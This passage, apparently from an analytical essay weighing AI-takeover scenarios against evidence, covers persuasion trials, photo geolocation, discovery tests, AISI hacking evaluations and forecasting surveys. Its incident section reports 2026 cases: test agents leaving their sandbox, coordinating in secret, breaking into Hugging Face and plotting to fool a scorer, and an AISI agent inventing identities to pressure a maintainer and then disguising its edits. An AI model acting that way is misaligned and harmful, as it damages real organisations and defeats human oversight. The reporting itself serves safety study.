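An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that about one person in eight moved from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move. These would be very different persuasive powers. In the trial with the debaters, 48 percent of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. That is a large share, but most of these people had probably never promised anyone to oppose the policy, and they lost nothing by changing their minds.

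A 13-point shift moves someone from 40 to 53, past the halfway mark. A gatekeeper who has resolved never to open the box may start at 2, and the same shift would move that person only to 15.

In the petition study, the models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but changed behaviour mainly among people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as the difference between persuading people and mobilising them. The trials provide the least evidence about people like a firm gatekeeper, who disagrees and would have to act anyway. The requests were also small, such as a signature or part of a pound.

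Some of the trials' other limits matter less when an AI is trying to persuade its keeper to let it out of a box than they would in an election. An effect that fades within months still lasts long enough for the keeper to open the box, if that takes only a minute. The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on these trials, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people may not choose to have long, fact-filled conversations with an AI outside a survey, but an AI's keeper may have to have them as part of the job.

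An AI also doesn't need to persuade a particular person if any one of many will do. If it had a 1 percent chance of persuading each of 100 people, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 63 percent chance of persuading at least one.

The trials can't establish whether the real figure for each person is 1 percent or one in a million. They also don't test what happens when the first person to refuse tells the other 99.

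### Placing a photograph

The story of the falling apple depends on a different ability, inferring a lot from very little data. Alexander's GeoGuessr test for Astral Codex Ten, in May 2025, was a small experiment on this. The successes of OpenAI's o3 in Nepal and on the Texas plain are impressive only if it wasn't cheating, so Alexander took precautions. He re-saved screenshots of the pictures, which removes the hidden location data that cameras attach, and flipped them left to right to make them harder to match with pictures online. Only one picture came from within a thousand miles of where he was, so guessing his location wouldn't have helped much.

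He also used a long prompt by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had reported that o3 could identify a beach in Monterey, California, from a single photo. The prompt tells the model to list what it can see, keep considering several possible locations and argue against its first guess.

Some of the model's wrong answers are as informative as its correct ones. It placed Alexander's old house, which is in Michigan, in a suburb of Minneapolis, and gave about 70 percent confidence in the metropolitan area. Alexander looked up the street it had named and found that it looked uncannily like his own. For the brown rectangle, the model had ranked the Mekong low, partly because dams have changed the river's colour. After he told it the photo dated from 2008, it ranked the Mekong first, though it chose a spot more than a thousand miles from the right one.

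The results had calmed Alexander a little, but he wasn't sure he should trust this reaction, because any feat can seem ordinary once it has happened.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* collects tests that readers ran themselves. The most thorough used ten photos and the same prompt. o3 came within 3 km on four of them, including a resort in Costa Rica and a fort in Maryland. It was off by more than 3,000 km on three others, and it placed a scene from central Illinois in Japan. The median error was about 255 km. Other readers got poor results with streets in Siberia and with mountains in Kyrgyzstan that o3 placed in Colorado.

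The reader with the ten photos noticed that the model did best at places where tourists take many pictures. Alexander thought this was the most useful rule anyone had offered, since Piper's beach and his own trail in Nepal are both popular and his house in Michigan isn't. Another reader argued that the trail was an easy guess, because someone who plants a flag among rocks in high mountains is quite likely to be near Everest. Alexander doubted that this was the whole explanation and tried other mountains. The model recognised the upper slopes of Mount Fuji from a similarly vague picture, but Mount Olympus was only its third guess, even from the full photo.

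The tourist rule also explains how a model can locate a photo that contains little information. The model has learned from an enormous number of other photos, many captioned with their locations, so it can combine the faint clues in the picture with a good idea of where people take pictures. An AI that has seen only three frames of an apple has no comparable knowledge to draw on.

Matches against people suggest that o3 was about as good as a very strong human player. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player—Even with Fake EXIF Data* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, who was just short of GeoGuessr's top division. The model guessed better in only two rounds but won on total score. Patterson also planted false location data in some pictures. The data in one pointed to Bangkok, but the model's response was that the scene was obviously in the Andes.

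The model could search the web during the match, which human players normally can't do. Patterson, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, says this probably mattered in a round set in Austria, where the model found a website naming the town, but that it was still very capable without searching. Alexander thought the match was a poor test of the upper limit of the model's ability because Patterson hadn't used Piper's prompt and about half the pictures contained place names, so even an untrained player could get close.

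One reader suggested that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on this task, because the answers are easy to check. That would make the result less surprising and less relevant to general intelligence. But on one benchmark, models with less of this kind of training did almost as well.

### Physics without Einstein

To test whether an AI can make a discovery from the evidence, researchers have to keep it from reading about the discovery first. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI only what people knew before a scientific breakthrough and seeing whether it can make the breakthrough itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours a version in which the AI's knowledge stops just before 1905 and it has to come up with special relativity. He says current systems clearly can't do it.

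A model in this test is trained on a library's worth of text, so it starts with far more information than the AI in the apple story. Parts of special relativity were also already in print by then. George FitzGerald had suggested in 1889 that moving objects shrink, and Hendrik Lorentz published most of the necessary equations in 1904. It would still be remarkable for a model to put these together. General relativity would be a harder target, because physicists had worked out much less of it beforehand.

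Michael Hla, an independent researcher, spent about a month building a small version of the test. According to AI Productivity, a technology website, his model had 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He trained it on about 22 billion tokens (pieces of words) of text from before 1900, leaving out anything that mentioned Einstein, relativity or quantum mechanics. He then trained it further on about 2,600 old physics texts and used about 53,000 examples to teach it to answer questions. Finally, he described to it the experiments that had puzzled physicists at the time and asked what they meant.

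The results were mixed. At one point the model concluded from experiments on light that light must come in separate pieces, which resembles what Einstein proposed in 1905. But it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

Neither result is strong evidence. The physics texts included Newton's, and Newton already thought light was made of particles, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Hla also knew the answers when he chose which experiments to describe, whereas physicists in 1900 had thousands of results to consider and didn't know which few would overturn physics.

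The failures are weak evidence too, because the model was so small and had so little training text. Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many. Researchers can build a larger model, but the amount of text written in the nineteenth century is fixed. A model might therefore fail the test because there wasn't enough text to make it competent, and a modern model with the same ability to draw inferences might have succeeded.

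Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* describes a larger attempt by Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine. Their model, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on English texts published before 1931. That cut-off is too late to test the question in the article's title, because Einstein had already been world-famous for a decade. The team measured how well the model predicted later material, tested it on computer programming and compared it with a matching model trained on modern text. They also had trouble keeping later information out of the training data. Benrimoh and colleagues expect this to be a serious difficulty for any such test, and a single old book with a modern introduction could reveal the answer.

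*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, describes testing AI systems in invented universes to find out whether they can infer new rules or only variations on what they have already seen. This avoids the leaks, because the systems cannot have read about laws that have only just been invented. The drawback is that a law the designer considers strange may be much less strange than relativity was in 1905.

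Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models will fail at this kind of discovery because of how they work. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction, which finds patterns in data; deduction, which works out the consequences of what one already accepts; and abduction, which comes up with new explanations. In Zahavy's view, models have mastered induction and are quickly getting good at deduction, but they lack a way of doing abduction. The main example is general relativity, which Einstein found with very little data.

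If Zahavy is right, the obstacle is in the design of current models and might not affect a different kind of AI. Einstein's example also gives some support to the other side, because it showed that a mind with the right mathematics can get very far on scarce data. A lack of data therefore can't have stopped everyone else.

### Research nobody has published

A guess about where someone took a photo is easy to check, but most research questions have no known answer to check against. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many recent tests have found AI agents making progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, which has led people to speculate that AI will soon automate AI research. These tests leave out open-ended questions, which are a large part of AI research.

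In a test the article describes, researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. As in the Einstein test, the agents weren't supposed to have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach, but they knew the questions better than any other referee could.

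## Security evaluations and the 2026 incidents

Breaking into a computer is far easier to score than open-ended research. In a capture-the-flag test, the tester hides a secret string of characters (the flag) on a machine and asks an AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, to get it. An agent that produces the flag has normally broken in, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work.

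These tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do under conditions the tester has chosen. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with attacks, because they want to know what a model could do for someone who got around the filters. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the public version would do for an ordinary user. The tests also aren't designed to reveal what an agent will do unasked, though several tests in the summer of 2026 did reveal such behavior.

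### Measuring attacks in human hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expresses models' hacking ability in terms of human working time. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of small, self-contained hacking tasks, each labeled with the time a human expert would need. More than a third of these times come from timed attempts by experts, and the rest are expert estimates. AISI uses a model's results to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

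In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the length by nearly six. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested that spring, exceeded even the faster trend.

They also came close to the limit of what the test could measure. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had capped tokens at 2.5 million per task to hold scores down. Those results therefore give only a lower bound on the model's ability.

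Cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the agent has to string many steps together, are harder. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Both networks were undefended, and the agent started with a foothold inside.

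### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, which would still be high.

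The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research, and the agent's task was to take administrative control of the research section. AISI had not planted a route for it to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The simulated network lacked many defences. The machines had automated protection, but no security team watched the network, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored logins because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September onward. A setup mistake also gave the agents access to internal systems from the start, though no logins, so the test provides little evidence about breaking in from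 outside.

The network also had no cloud services, employees or forgotten old equipment, all of which can make a real company easier to attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he says the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team would have 15 hours to notice an intruder that needs that long to break in.

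Zero Energy is a precedent that supports a fairly strong argument for a lower bound on AI capability. If nobody interferes, an AI can navigate an unfamiliar and reasonably well-protected network on its own, and this costs less than a consultant charges for a day's work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, with a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it,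 though OpenAI could redact confidential details.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a named flaw in a piece of software, and no other flaw, to get a flag. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards for the test. It had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its other agents, but hadn't applied it to these.

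Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, some for days, and each was supposed to work alone without internet access. Isolation failed because they shared an internal service for downloading software, which could reach the internet and had previously unknown flaws.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, as OpenAI's two accounts show:

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
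|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left each other notes on the shared service during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw instances of both in late May |
| 26 and 27 June | Took administrative control of the service during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to the run and advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the service, which erased the notes. Tests resumed on 7 July |
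| 8 to 10 July | Started a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed | OpenAI describes no alert |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 and 20 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face the next day |

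On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July.

The June alert is the hardest part of this record to excuse. According to OpenAI, the staff who investigated it knew that agents were using the service as a message board. The people who led the response to the outage a week later didn't know, or didn't see why it mattered.

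Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to administrative access in several parts of the company's computing infrastructure. According to Dubach, a blogger, Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days.

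### What the agents were after

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited through the flaw the task specifies. That is more than the 22 percent the models had never answered correctly, so if the estimate is right, they must already have obtained flags for some impossible tasks by other means.

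Within hours of starting the new message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But the published paper on ExploitGym had convinced them that the scorer would check how they obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for a way to deceive the scorer, and hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. An agent could have submitted its calculated flag on the first day and received full marks, so the break-in did not raise the score.

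The two accounts differ slightly about the agents' motives. OpenAI says that looking up solutions online was a primary motive, while Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer mattered more. Of 100 agents they examined that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 did so partly for information about the scorer, and 89 partly for solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had itself taken part in the attack, classified the reasons, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work carefully.

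The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent joined in. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did.

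OpenAI attributes much of this to training. One of the research model's training runs rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. The agents had also learned to cooperate on shared tasks, and OpenAI believes they extended this behavior to agents they were never supposed to contact.

### Other tests that reached real targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. The incidents covered six runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned*, or about one in 23,500. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

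In these cases, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it, so it didn't have to break out of anything. Claude therefore had some reason to think its targets were fictional, whereas OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company. In its September assessment, Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. In at least one case, a model recognised that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

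AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several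 cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on an alert person.

AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but OpenAI notes that nobody had told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet. Some of the instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. Agents misbehaved in some of the correctly configured runs too, so the mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

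Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Google's models entered the systems of three companies. METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a rate from these known cases would require the total number of runs.

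### Compared with the imagined cases

The Hugging Face incident matches the scenarios most closely in how the agents found their route. They had a goal, the intended path was blocked, and they searched until they found another. Some people at OpenAI had seen in May and June that agents could get out through the software service, and in early July security staff blocked the flaws they had found. The agents then got out through a flaw that nobody had known about, much as the SmartVault's diamond disappears in a way its owner doesn't foresee.

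Like the imagined AI in the SmartVault, the agents also wanted a good score and were willing to falsify the evidence behind it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents made the record show a result different from the real one. All the cases they found were small experiments, and they saw no agent succeed in deleting earlier entries. Unlike the imagined AI, which understands what its overseers will see, these agents completely misunderstood their scorer.

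Coordination is the other strong match. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of AIs simply assumed that they would work together. Here, about 1,200 agents began to do so within days, without anyone arranging it. They divided the work and shared their discoveries, and some ruined their own chances on a task to get information for the group. The incident also weakens the objection that somebody in such a large conspiracy would give it away, since none of the agents told a human.

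But it was hardly a conspiracy against people. Most of the agents were copies of one model, trained to cooperate and facing the same obstacle, so they had little reason to betray each other. In Karnofsky's scenario, a far larger population of AIs would have to keep a hostile plan secret for much longer.

Sharing discoveries also makes plans with many steps more feasible, because once one agent posts a solution to a message board, all the others can start on the next obstacle. A group may therefore complete a plan that a single agent would almost certainly fail to complete, although copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots.

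In other respects the agents fell well short of the imagined superintelligence, because nothing they did required new science or an ability that people lack. They got into Hugging Face using exposed logins and software flaws. Some of the flaws were previously unknown, and finding them was impressive, but human researchers regularly find such flaws too.

They were also bad at staying hidden. In July they overloaded the service they depended on and set off a security investigation. They often worked around automated checks that blocked their next step, but Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid being noticed by people, though they warn that their AI-assisted search could have missed subtler deception. AISI's case is more worrying on this point because the agent with the invented identities tried to hide what it had done. It was also using an anonymity network, which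 set off AISI's alarm.

Much of the work was wasted. Hundreds of agents spent days preparing to fool a check that didn't exist. Others interfered with each other's commands, ignored requests to pause or raised false alarms. One confidently but wrongly predicted when the system would next reset.

The agents also did not resist being switched off. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. The agents had spread through another company's network, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers to run.

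These events don't test whether an AI can get past an air gap. OpenAI's sandbox had a path to the internet through the shared service, Anthropic's test environment was connected by mistake, and AISI's was connected on purpose. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but the agents' goal was inside the simulation, so they didn't need to leave. Human researchers have sent a signal from a physically disconnected computer to a receiver they had prepared, but no AI did so in these events.

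The incidents are also a poor test of how agents perform against alert defenders. Hugging Face shut the agents out, but most had already stopped by then. The agent that tried to persuade a person to do something risky pressured only one maintainer and failed, and a single case adds little to the persuasion trials.

### A warning shot or a badly built sandbox?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" showing that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and do dangerous things no human told them to do. Cotra goes further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), saying that this major warning shot might be the last. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

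Others see a failure to build a secure test. Ross McKerchar, security chief at the company Sophos, argues that the break-in had more to do with containment than with a new kind of attacker. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents and thinks that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* collects more sceptical views, including the suspicion that such disclosures are partly marketing. It also reports the objection that none of this would have happened without prompting, and the testers had indeed told the agents to break into something.

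The critics are right that better isolation would probably have prevented this particular break-in. OpenAI's follow-up tests partly support them. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve it.

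Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a test involves tens of thousands of agents. As a rough estimate, it would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and it took only one to start the message board.

Isolation also limits only what an agent can reach. In the AISI and Anthropic incidents, the agents already had internet access, and some used it to attack real targets. A stronger sandbox would have hidden this tendency without removing it, and agents often need internet access for ordinary work. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident said that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

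The NCSC's assessment is about people who use AI to attack others. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that Britain faced a possible surge in attacks because AI was letting attackers find and exploit old weaknesses at far greater scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The NCSC's annual report also describes attacks as easier, faster and cheaper, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. On 24 November the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, CyberScoop reported. It had seen nothing novel in them and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

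So far, this counts against scenarios in which AI attackers succeed through methods beyond human understanding. It is weaker evidence against scenarios that require only many ordinary attacks.

The NCSC was also describing the attacks it had seen, in which criminals often used cheap models that anyone can download. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model it had tested, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If the gap stays the same, a downloadable model about as good at hacking will come out between roughly March and June 2027, and attackers will be able to run it without any safeguards.

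## Forecasts, surveys and their record

When AISI, which tests AI systems, built Zero Energy, it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did. People who call a scenario plausible or far-fetched make a similar judgement, usually without giving a date. Researchers have collected thousands of dated forecasts, and enough of those dates have passed to compare some of the forecasts with what happened.

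### The surveys and the tournament

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, with 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, and cautions that respondents' predictions aren't a reliable guide to the truth. For the latest round, in December 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed answers from 1,580, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results came out only in September 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

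The survey's main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The instructions, as quoted in thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, include "Think feasibility, not adoption". The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of reaching this point by 2061 in the first round, 2059 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

When the 2024 question was about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2098, which is 56 years later. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. The gap resembles the conjunction fallacy and suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind. The analysis adds some uncertainty too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gives three pairs of a year and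 a probability. Analysts then have to choose a curve to fit each person's answers and a way of combining the curves.

Forecasts of specific feats can be just as unstable. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2059 as the 50 percent date for an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller, but in 2019 the date was 2034. Researchers surveyed in both years moved their date for human-level AI later, from 2062 to 2076.

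AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer in 2024 was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of the question pushes the answers up. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Both results can be right, since someone can give a catastrophe a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fake videos.

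From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament intended to get people with different views to persuade each other. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters and paid them for accuracy and persuasion. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presented the institute's results in 2023. The experts' median forecast for the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not converge, although the organisers had hoped they would.

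The institute then put 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI through weeks of structured discussion (Rosenberg et al., *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics ended with a median forecast of 0.12 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group with 20 percent. Their forecasts of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years were much closer, at 30 and 40 percent, so part of the dispute was about timing. The most useful question they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but the answer would probably close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

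Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a panel of experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The panel had 339 experts when the institute announced it that November. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a June 2026 round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes forecasts from an earlier round about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

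| Who answered, and when | Question | Kind of question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply? | General capability | 2042 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Will AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | General risk | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Will AI cause extinction by 2100? | General risk | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
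| Panel, 2025 | Will AI solve a Millennium problem by 2040? | Specific feat | A quarter of experts 81% or more, a quarter 30% or less |
| Panel, 2026 | When will AI do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success? | Specific feat | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 |

None of these questions is about a specific scenario, such as one involving an air gap, a vault or a nanomachine. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may be picturing nanomachines, a plague or nothing in particular, so the number doesn't support any one scenario. Carlsmith, at least, stated the premises behind his estimate.

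The wording of the questions also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. The experts had actually been asked to predict what share of the panel would later say that events had most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that it corrected this after criticism, some of it from titotal. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a separate panel of 272 experts rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded.

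### Feats that came early

The clearest underestimate was of AI progress on a written test of virology troubleshooting. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on the test, and most said after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties.

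The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about something that was about to happen. This error also affected their risk estimates. They put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models reached this level.

The Forecasting Research Institute later collected forecasts of a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's skills in laboratory work, rather than on a written test. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters did better than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak.

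Forecasters' errors were larger in mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks.

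Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the seven Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. One of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. According to Understanding AI, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it, produced with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

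The researchers had expected the result to take about thirty years, but it came in less than two. Todd, who writes about AI and thought his own forecasts fairly bold, had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected models to move so quickly from solving hard problems with known answers to producing new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted anything like it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

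A judgement based on current failures can quickly go out of date, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

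Designers of such tests look for tasks that current models fail, which partly explains the low first scores. The 30-point difference between setups also shows that what a model can do depends on the software around it, so questions about its abilities need to specify that software.

### Minsky's machine and the real proof

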